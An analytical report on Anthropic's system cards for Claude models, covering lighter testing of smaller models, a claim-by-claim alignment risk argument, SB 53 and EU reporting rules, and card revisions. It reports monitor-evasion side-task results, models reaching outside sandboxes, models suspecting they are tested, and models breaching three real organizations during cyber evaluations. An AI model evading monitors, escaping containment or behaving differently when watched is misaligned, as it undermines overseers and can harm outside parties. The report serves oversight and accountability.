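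The finding about Opus 5.5 was fairly secure. It scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach 85%. METR's outside testing was consistent with this. In biology, experts tested Opus 5.5 by hand and found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users from other fields did not notice.

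Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5 mentions no such work with experts. On CB-1, it cites three automated tests, on which Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5. On CB-2, Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was similar to Opus 5 or weaker, and well below Opus 5.5, partly because it struggled with long, open-ended research tasks.

Anthropic used this second comparison to decide which safeguards Sonnet 5.5 needed, as well as how much to test it. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5 has the lighter ones from Opus 5. If Anthropic had underestimated Sonnet 5.5's biology skills, users would have access to abilities that it restricts in Opus 5.5. A carried-over conclusion needs better evidence when it leads to weaker safeguards than when it only saves a trial.

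The overall index is little help on this point. Sonnet 5.5 scored almost six points higher than Opus 5 had in July. If Anthropic did not rescale the index in between, that would make Sonnet 5.5 more than twice as likely to succeed. Yet Anthropic places it at or below Opus 5 for novel weapons. Both can be true, because a model can improve at coding without improving at biology, but then the claim about weapons depends entirely on the biology tests.

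Anthropic's summary for Haiku 5.5, a month later, makes the ranking harder to follow. It places Haiku 5.5 "below" Opus 5 for novel weapons and "well below" Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. This suggests that Sonnet 5.5 ranks above Opus 5, with the models that have the broader safeguards, but it may just be loose wording. A table with the scores side by side would show whether Sonnet 5.5 does rank above Opus 5.

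### Haiku 5.5

Claude Haiku 5.5 is the clearest case of lighter testing, because Anthropic stated what it skipped and why. Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, with no human experts or participants, because the model was "not at the frontier".

Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher on four automated tests related to CB-1, but lower than Opus 5. Anthropic treated it as meeting the CB-1 threshold and gave it the same safeguards as those two models. A year earlier, Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, without the extra protection against weapons misuse. Haiku therefore moved up a level of safeguards with less human testing than Opus 4 had before moving to ASL-3. That seems fine, because a trial with participants could at most have shown that the safeguards were unnecessary.

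For CB-2, however, Anthropic used the comparison to conclude that a danger was absent. But Haiku 5.5 did better than two reference models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, on one part of a test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic discounted this result because the model had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on long research tasks.

That explanation is plausible for Haiku working alone. But a scientist who already knows how to design sequences might need only the predictions, and an automated test doesn't measure what that scientist could do with Haiku. A short session with one or two experts would have shown whether the combination was worrying. The risk is still small, since making a weapon takes much more than a good RNA prediction. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that didn't fit its ranking.

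Anthropic did test Haiku's behavior directly instead of relying on results from the stronger models. In one test of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task unnoticed when the monitor can't see its reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku scored lower partly because it often declined to try, so a version trained to cooperate might do better.

### Mythos 5.2, claim by claim

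Anthropic has no stronger model to compare its frontier models with, and it tests them much more. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security. METR tested an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the released one.

Anthropic also brought in people for the biology tests. Participants worked on one of two scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare-earth elements, with 16 people in each. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the card:

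- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In all, 27 of the 32 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No submission, from this model or an earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but a poor judge of which ideas were new and which details mattered. No automated test would have shown this contrast so clearly. Anthropic had no evidence of this kind for Haiku 5.5.

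Even for its frontier model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated an existing argument about alignment risk instead of writing a new one. The argument in the August Risk Report rested on eight claims, and Anthropic went through them and noted what had changed. In the first claim, "covert capabilities" means the ability to do harmful things without getting caught. Misalignment is "pervasive" if a model has harmful aims nearly everywhere, and "context-dependent" if they appear only in certain situations. The last column follows Mowshowitz's account.

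| | Claim in the August Risk Report | With Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Weaker |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Unchanged |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Weaker |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Unchanged |
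| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Unchanged |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Unchanged |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Unchanged |

Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at acting covertly, but Anthropic did not think the difference was large enough to undermine the argument. The gain in capability also weakened one piece of support for each of claims 3 and 4. Anthropic kept both claims because it thought its conclusions had more support than they needed.

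Claim 3, for example, has four supports: experience with earlier Claude models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Only the alignment assessment got weaker. But from each support alone, Anthropic judged misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reached "very unlikely" by combining them. Combining them justifies that rating only if the supports are fairly independent. Experience with earlier models presumably comes largely from earlier alignment assessments, so a model that can fool the current assessment casts some doubt on that support too.

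The August report listed four limitations of the argument, and two became more pressing within three months: models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believed. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behavior in real use harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside tests and studies of the model's internal workings.

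In the sandbox scenarios, Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is strong evidence of better training, unless the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Mythos 5.2 did show such suspicion, so it is difficult to say how much of the drop would hold in ordinary use.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz likes the format of updating an argument claim by claim, but fears that it creates a bias. An author who starts from last time's argument tends to repeat it, and can dismiss each change as too small to matter. The argument may then stay in place after the evidence stops supporting it. Mythos 5.2 shows how this could happen. Three of the eight claims became weaker, and the overall rating stayed at "low". The next model could weaken the same three a little more, and a list of changes would not show how much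 they had weakened in total.

His second objection is that Anthropic doesn't say in advance what would change its mind. The biology scores went up but the conclusion stayed the same, and he asked what score would have crossed the threshold. He raised the same question about hacking, where one benchmark was nearly saturated. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by intuition. He expects a model to eventually overcome the weaknesses that the experts keep finding, and he is not convinced that these methods will reveal it beforehand.

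The objection about thresholds is the more serious one. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic published numerical limits for its weapons trial, so readers could see how close Opus 4 came to them. When Anthropic instead judges that a model still makes too many mistakes to replace an expert, it may well be right, but outsiders can't check how close the model came. For research automation, Anthropic still gives a figure, the 85% on its engineering test. A similar figure for the biology exercise, such as a feasibility score that would trigger a review, would answer much of the criticism.

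Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with most of the decisions. He accepted that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 and tentatively accepted the low rating for misalignment, but he rejected Anthropic's finding on research automation. He conceded that, with releases this frequent, updating the old argument "essentially has to be the way it works". He wrote that if the arguments were valid before, they are mostly still valid.

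He works under the same pressure. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, his review of the September card, he noted that the card ran to more than 200 pages and said he would focus on what had changed because such cards had become so frequent. He did the same for Mythos 5.2. One of the cards' most thorough outside readers therefore concentrates on the same changes as Anthropic, and neither pays much attention to the parts they both regard as settled.

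The Risk Report is the natural place to reconsider those parts, because Anthropic has to make the whole argument there, not only list the changes. The next report is due by February 2027 under the six-month limit. Until then, the low alignment rating for Mythos 5.2 depends on an argument Anthropic wrote before releasing the model.

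## Legal duties to report on new and modified models

Until 2026, no American law required Anthropic to publish a system card. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he then convened a working group to develop a new policy. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish what they do.

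### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act has no grace period for this report, so a card published a week after the model is late.

The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must add summaries of:

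- the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its own published framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model

Anthropic is far above the revenue limit. A system card of any length satisfies the act if it contains all this information. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

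The summaries need to cover only catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. These thresholds are much lower than those in Anthropic's first RSP, but a developer could still comply without publishing anything about political bias, wrongful refusals or cheating on coding tasks.

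"Deploy" means making the model available to third parties for use. Offering a model only to approved organizations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, therefore counts as deploying it. Giving METR a copy for testing doesn't count, and neither does use by Anthropic's own staff. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see the summary. The act therefore did not require a public report on Mythos Preview while Anthropic was using it internally before the announcement.

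A "frontier model" is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an upgraded model can exceed the threshold even if the original did not. For example, if a developer spent 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on an upgrade, only the upgraded version would be a frontier model. Unlike effective compute in the old RSP, this total does not account for improvements in efficiency or depend on which model the developer last tested.

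### The meaning of "substantially modified"

The act does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes this as part of maintaining the framework. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to write a definition into their internal policies and lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the changes to consider.

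This gives developers a lot of freedom, within limits. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't loosen the definition before a launch and keep the change secret for longer than that. It can also be fined for breaking its own framework, though this gives it a reason to keep the definition vague, since a vague definition is harder to break. The legislature also told courts to interpret the act "liberally" in line with its purposes, so a judge could reject a definition under which only a completely retrained model counts.

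Another California law, a 2024 statute on training data called AB 2013, does define the similar term "substantial modification". It means a new version or other update that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, including through fine-tuning. That definition does not govern SB 53, but a court looking for the ordinary meaning of the words might well consult it. Most named Claude upgrades would probably meet it.

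The act does not define "new" either. A developer that sells an upgrade under a new name, with its own identifier and launch post, would have trouble arguing that it is not new. The question of substantial modification therefore matters most when the name stays the same, as with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its coding ability and refusals had changed so much that it would count as substantially modified under almost any sensible definition. A small fix to the model's tone would not count, and for changes between these extremes, the answer depends on the framework.

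### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on December 19, 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The FCF covers hacking, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities in these areas and explains how Anthropic protects its models from theft and responds to incidents.

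Anthropic keeps the FCF separate from the RSP, which it calls its voluntary safety policy. California can fine Anthropic for failing to follow the FCF, which the company adopted under SB 53, but not simply for falling short of a voluntary policy. Anthropic's duties under SB 53 therefore stayed the same when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026.

The act requires the FCF to explain how Anthropic identifies a substantially modified model. Anthropic did not summarize that explanation when it announced the framework. The introduction to the Fable 5.1 card refers to the FCF for Anthropic's legal obligations but doesn't mention modified models. Customers who read only the announcements and cards therefore can't tell which upgrades Anthropic would consider too small to report.

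Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes that federal law require developers to publish a system card at deployment and update it if they "substantially" revise the model. Anthropic repeated the proposal when it announced the FCF. Under such a rule, a developer could document an upgrade by adding to an existing card, as Anthropic did in 2024. Anthropic does not specify how large a revision has to be, and SB 53 has the same gap.

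### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic signed the Code and uses the FCF to comply with it. A single framework can serve both the EU and California regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, also combines material from both.

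The central document is the Model Report, in which the developer describes the model, the risks it assessed and the safeguards it added, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer submits the report by the model's release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can first send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

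The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. More training, new tools or a serious incident could each give it such a reason. If the developer itself changed the model, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

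This trigger is better than California's because it depends on risk instead of the size of the change. A small change that weakens a safeguard would require an update, while a large improvement in translation might not. But the trigger is harder for outsiders to check, since they would need to know the argument in the original report.

The Code allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer" model. For each risk, the developer compares the model with a reference model that has already gone through the full process. The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to happen. It must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies still needs a Model Report, but the developer can skip independent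 outside evaluation and the six-month updates.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers publish a summary of the Model Report, without sensitive details, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

### Publishing and testing

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. It doesn't list required tests, set a minimum level of effort or require outside evaluators for a particular model. A developer that ran four automated tests and used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting this truthfully, provided its framework allowed such a light assessment. The framework sets how thorough the testing must be, and the state can enforce the testing promises a developer makes there.

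The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Anthropic may therefore carry over a conclusion from a stronger model if it has reasonable grounds and doesn't pretend to have run new tests. Calling a partial assessment "comprehensive", as it did in October 2024, would be harder to defend, although Anthropic could point out that it disclosed the difference later in the same document.

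The balance is nearly the reverse in the EU. Signatories of the Code have to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and, unless an exception applies, let independent experts test them. But most of the resulting evidence goes to a regulator rather than the public. European customers could therefore benefit from deeper testing than Californians do, but be able to read less about it.

### Two cases

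Anthropic released Opus 4.1 before SB 53 took effect, so the first column of this table covers a similar upgrade released in late 2026. The second covers a small model like Haiku 5.5. The answers are based on an analysis of the legal texts, and no court or regulator has confirmed them.

| | Upgrade like Opus 4.1 | Small model like Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public report due in California? | Probably, if training passed 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if training passed 10²⁶ operations, which is less certain |
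| Deadline in California | At or before deployment | At or before deployment |
| Is a short addendum enough in California? | Yes, if it contains every required item | Possibly, but a separate card is safer |
| Report to the EU's AI Office? | Probably an update, before release | Yes, by release, if training passed 10²⁵ operations |
| Public summary in the EU? | Probably, unless the model counts as similarly safe | Not if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk |

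Opus 4.1 might count as a new model because it had a new name and Anthropic recommended it over Opus 4 for every use. If the only test were whether a model was "substantially modified", Anthropic might successfully argue that it had barely changed Opus 4 and expected the upgrade to behave similarly. A cautious lawyer would treat Opus 4.1 as new and advise publishing a report on release day, as Anthropic did in 2025 without any legal duty.

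A 22-page addendum is long enough, but it would be open to challenge if it sent readers to the older card for the intended uses or the results of the risk assessments. The act requires a report "containing" the listed items and has no provision for incorporating them by reference. The basic items take little space. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, covers contact details, output and languages in a few lines, though it describes Claude only as "multilingual" and doesn't list the languages it supports.

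European rules treat the upgrade from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 differently. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count later versions that a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as one model, so Anthropic would probably update the existing Model Report instead of writing a new one. To get the lighter treatment, it would have to show that Opus 4.1 was no more capable than Opus 4 in the relevant areas. Anthropic could call Opus 4.1's slightly higher scores on some hacking and biology tests negligible, but the AI Office might disagree.

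Haiku 5.5 is clearly a new model, so the only doubt about whether California requires a report on it is how much computation its training took. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as any model above a computing threshold, so Anthropic's reason for testing Haiku 5.5 lightly, that it was not at the frontier of capability, is irrelevant here. Small models take less computation to train, but Anthropic has not said how much Haiku 5.5 took. If it is below the threshold, California requires no report on it, however capable it is. If it is above, Anthropic has to summarize its risk assessments, and a truthful account of automated tests would be enough.

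In the EU, Haiku 5.5 might not qualify for lighter treatment on biological risk, even though it was weaker than Opus 5 on most tests. It scored higher than Opus 5 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, and the Code does not let a developer offset one higher score with several lower ones. Anthropic would have to show that the difference was negligible or that the test was not relevant. Its published explanation, that Haiku had trouble using the predictions, does not obviously show either.

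### Enforcement, guidance and New York's RAISE Act

Only California's attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53, and only against a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for Anthropic, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known fine or lawsuit over a missing, late or incomplete transparency report, and no known official guidance on what "substantially modified" means.

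The state's first scheduled review may not fill this gap. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which they currently can't do for Haiku 5.5. A different threshold could therefore settle whether small models are covered, but "substantially modified" is not among the three terms under review.

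New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Like SB 53, the amended act appears to require a report before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It doesn't apply retroactively to Opus 4.1 or the launch of Haiku 5.5, but it could apply to the next Claude upgrade. If New York's regulators explain what they consider a substantial modification, developers will have a strong reason to use the same standard in California, since few would want to prepare two sets of documents for one release.

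## Release dates, document dates and later corrections

California now requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a covered model, so even one day's delay could put Anthropic in breach. Outsiders can check the exact day for only some Claude releases, because the date on a title page doesn't prove when the file went online, and Anthropic sometimes replaces a card with a revised version at the same web address.

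### Evidence of release-day publication

People outside Anthropic sometimes provide the best evidence of when a card was published. On June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, someone linked to the models' card on the forum Hacker News, and within an hour a reader was quoting from it. Anthropic also dated the title page June 9 and, in its launch post, referred readers to the card for the full alignment results.

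A changelog, the dated list of corrections at the front of a revised card, can help establish when the card was first published. Anthropic dated its first correction to the Claude Opus 4.5 card November 24, 2025, the model's release day, and mentioned a "previous version", so the card must have been out by then. Anthropic dated the Claude Mythos Preview card April 7, 2026, and made its first corrections the next day.

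Other evidence is weaker. A company can add a link to a launch post later, and a title page dated "November 2025" would still be accurate if the card came out six days late. An archived copy shows only the latest date by which a card was public. Claude Sonnet 5 was released on June 30, 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), a record from a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, lists a copy from July 8. The card was therefore public within eight days, but the copy doesn't show whether it was public on release day.

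The table covers the releases from Claude 2 to Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the exact release dates up to Sonnet 5 come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, an online list of Claude models. "Unclear" means the evidence doesn't establish the day, not that the card was late. A dash means the page count is uncertain or there is no known revision.

| Model | Released | Document and its date | Pages | Out by release day? | Known revisions |
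|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 11, 2023 | Card, exact day unclear | – | Probably | – |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | August 9, 2023 | None known | – | No known document | – |
| Claude 2.1 | November 21, 2023 | Appendix, undated | 2 | Unclear | – |
| Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet (Haiku on March 13) | March 4, 2024 | Card, March 2024 | – | Unclear | Addenda in June and October 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | Addendum, June 20, 2024 | 8 | Yes | – |
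| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 22, 2024 | Addendum, October 22, 2024 | 14 | Yes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 4, 2024 | Same addendum | 14 | Yes, 13 days early | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | Card, exact day unclear | About 40 | Unclear | – |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | Card, May 2025 | 120 | Unclear | September 2, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | Addendum, August 5, 2025 | 22 | Yes | – |
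| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Card, September 2025 | – | Unclear | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | Card, October 2025 | – | Unclear | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | Card, November 2025 | About 153 | Yes | November 24 and 25, December 5, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Card, February 2026 | – | Unclear | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | Card, February 2026 | – | Unclear | – |
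| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Card, April 7, 2026 | 244 | Yes | April 8, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | Card, exact day unclear | – | Unclear | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | Card, May 2026 | Over 240 | Unclear | – |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Card, June 9, 2026 | 319 | Yes | June 11, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30, 2026 | Card, exact day unclear | – | Unclear; public by July 8 | July 10, 2026 |
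| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Card, July 2026 | – | Unclear | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Card, September 2026 | Over 200 | Unclear | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Card, exact day unclear | – | Unclear | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Card, exact day unclear | – | Unclear | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Card, exact day unclear | – | Unclear | – |
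| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | Card, exact day unclear | – | Probably | – |

The sources differ by a day on the release date of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to systems-analysis.ru, the model's identifier contains June 20, but Anthropic's announcement page gives June 21. The addendum was on time by either date. The page count for the Mythos Preview card comes from *Overview*, a wiki about that card.

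### Does every release get a card?

Anthropic promised in its early days to release model cards with all future models. Claude Instant 1.2 is the only model in the table with no known document of its own, and Anthropic may have released it before making the promise. The first Claude models, from March 2023, had no card either. Claude 1.3 came out that April, and Anthropic published test results for it in July as a comparison for Claude 2.

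Whether Anthropic kept the promise depends on whether a supplement counts as a card, and Anthropic seems to think it does. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its last five system cards had no separate capabilities section, because it had put those results in launch posts. The October 2024 addendum did report capabilities, and Anthropic had published only four full cards since then, so the fifth must be the Opus 4.1 addendum. The *Model cards* page in Anthropic's developer documentation also lists that addendum as a "System Card".

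The definition has hardly mattered since September 2025, because all sixteen releases from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2 got a full card. If the promise also means publishing the card on release day, Anthropic clearly kept it for three of the sixteen and probably for Fable 5.2. There is no sign that any of the other cards were late.

A promise about releases also does not cover changes to a model that customers already use. For example, Anthropic added image input to Claude 3.5 Haiku without releasing a new model, so a card for every release would still have left the change undocumented.

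### Small corrections and additions

Most known revisions are minor. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic corrected "without or without" to "with or without". In the Mythos Preview card, it fixed two model names. Two days after the Fable 5 release, it changed British spellings to American ones and replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several charts.

A few small corrections could affect a customer's choices. Anthropic first wrote that Fable 5 performed best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, then corrected this to "high effort". The effort setting controls how much text a model generates while working on a problem, and customers pay for that text. A firm that relied on the original version might have chosen max effort and paid more for a worse result.

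Anthropic also removed a quotation attributed to Claude from the Mythos Preview card the day after release. This change matters more than correcting a misspelled name because readers may treat a model's words as evidence of how it behaves.

Some revisions added information. On December 5, 2025, eleven days after the Opus 4.5 release, Anthropic added a paragraph saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The first version of that section did not include this confirmation. The practice matters for safety because testers read the chain of thought to find out whether a model is deceiving them, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its intentions.

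### The ARC-AGI-1 error in the Opus 4.5 card

The most serious known error in the Opus 4.5 card was about training data for ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new case. The benchmark has a public training set, a public test set and a "semi-private" set that its organizers hold back. A high score should show that a model can work out unfamiliar rules, so it matters which puzzles the model was trained on.

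In the first version of the card, Anthropic reported that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set. It had actually combined the public training and test sets, reshuffled the puzzles and divided them again, so some of the official test puzzles had almost certainly ended up in the training data. The first version also included a chart of scores on the public test set. That chart could have made Opus 4.5 look better than it was, because a model can rely partly on memory to solve puzzles it has trained on.

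Anthropic replaced the chart with the scores the ARC Foundation reported on the semi-private set, and wrote that it had not trained on that set. These scores are a much better guide to how the model handles new puzzles. They still aren't perfectly comparable with those of a model trained only on the official training set, because Opus 4.5 was trained on more puzzles of the same kind.

The changelog entry is confusing because Anthropic wrote that the old chart showed public test scores, but also that "all reported numbers were from testing on a semi-private set". Both statements can be true only if "all reported numbers" excludes those in the old chart.

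Anthropic corrected the ARC-AGI-1 error on release day, so few readers can have relied on the wrong version. By comparison, Anthropic took four weeks to add its correction about impossible coding tasks to the Claude 4 card. The ARC-AGI-1 error also affected a capability score rather than a safety finding. But outsiders can rarely catch a false statement about training data, so they depend on the developer to correct it.

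### The Sonnet 5 revision

The July 2026 revision of the Sonnet 5 card was far smaller than the number of changed sentences suggests. ConductAtlas compared two copies of the card and counted 251 sentences modified, one added and one removed between July 8 and July 14. Nearly all the modifications were to spacing, punctuation and page breaks.

ConductAtlas identified one substantive change, which was to the section on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic updated this section on July 10 and included instructions for reproducing the evaluation through its public API. ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the safety findings or risk ratings.

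Outside developers can now check one more result, which is a useful addition even ten days after release. The new changelog also helped. Without it, readers would have had to search 251 altered sentences for the one section that mattered.

### The changed safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic's June 11 revision of the Fable 5 card mattered more to customers, although it mainly recorded a change in the product rather than correcting a mistake. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems, and that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". A developer could therefore have received deliberately weaker help without being told.

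Two days later, the safeguard instead passed such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic rewrote the description and noted that the safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. It also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguard and clarified that the welfare chapter's concerns were about the old version.

Anthropic listed these changes in detail, so later readers can tell that the safeguard was once different. They would have to find an older copy or a quotation, such as the one on Hacker News, to read the original text. That text still matters to anyone who tested Fable 5 on machine-learning work in its first two days, because the safeguard may have lowered their results.

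Relatively few customers can have been affected. According to systems-analysis.ru, access to both models stopped on June 12 under a US export-control directive, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on July 1. By then the card described the new safeguard.

### Finding the current document

Anthropic's own lists of model cards have not always been up to date, which can make new or revised cards harder for customers to find. In June 2026, the newest entries on the developer documentation's list were still Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had since released Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, each with a card.

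The Transparency Hub was more current, but it also lagged. On November 30, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, then the newest model, the Hub's Model Report still carried the date October 2 and opened with summaries of Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

The Hub also gives only the month of each release, so readers can't use it to check whether a card came out on time. A list of exact dates for each release, card and revision would be easy to maintain and would resolve most of the open questions in the table above.

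### What release-day cards left out

Some evidence arrives too late for any release-day card. The US and British institutes published their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model launched. In other cases, Anthropic chose not to do an analysis before release. For Opus 4.5, it did only a preliminary alignment audit instead of making a full argument that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. It had written a separate report making such an argument for Opus 4, and it promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

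On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organizations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, and the earliest of these evaluations was in April.

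It is hard to say whether the cards should have covered these incidents, because the disclosure date alone doesn't show when Anthropic discovered them. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in mid-April and Mythos 5 in June. It could have included any incidents that it knew about when it published the Mythos 5 card.

Anthropic responded by raising its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty, which seems right. The incidents were partly failures of Anthropic's own test setup, so they don't prove that the models had harmful aims, but they did show that a model could cause real damage during a supposedly contained test.

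Newer documents include this explanation. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic linked its risk rating to the incidents and referred readers to the August report. It also explained the higher rating in the Hub's summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has amended the cards for the two affected public models. The only known revision of the Mythos 5 card is from June 11, seven weeks before the disclosure. A short note about the breach of real organizations on the first page of each card, with a link to the Risk Report, would be enough. Anthropic could easily add one, since it already revises cards to fix spelling.

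### Mythos 5.2 and the stock market filing

The Mythos 5.2 card came five months after Mythos 5 and was out of date on an important point within a day. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires filing a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and amended it on November 2. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and amended the S-1 again on November 10, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported.

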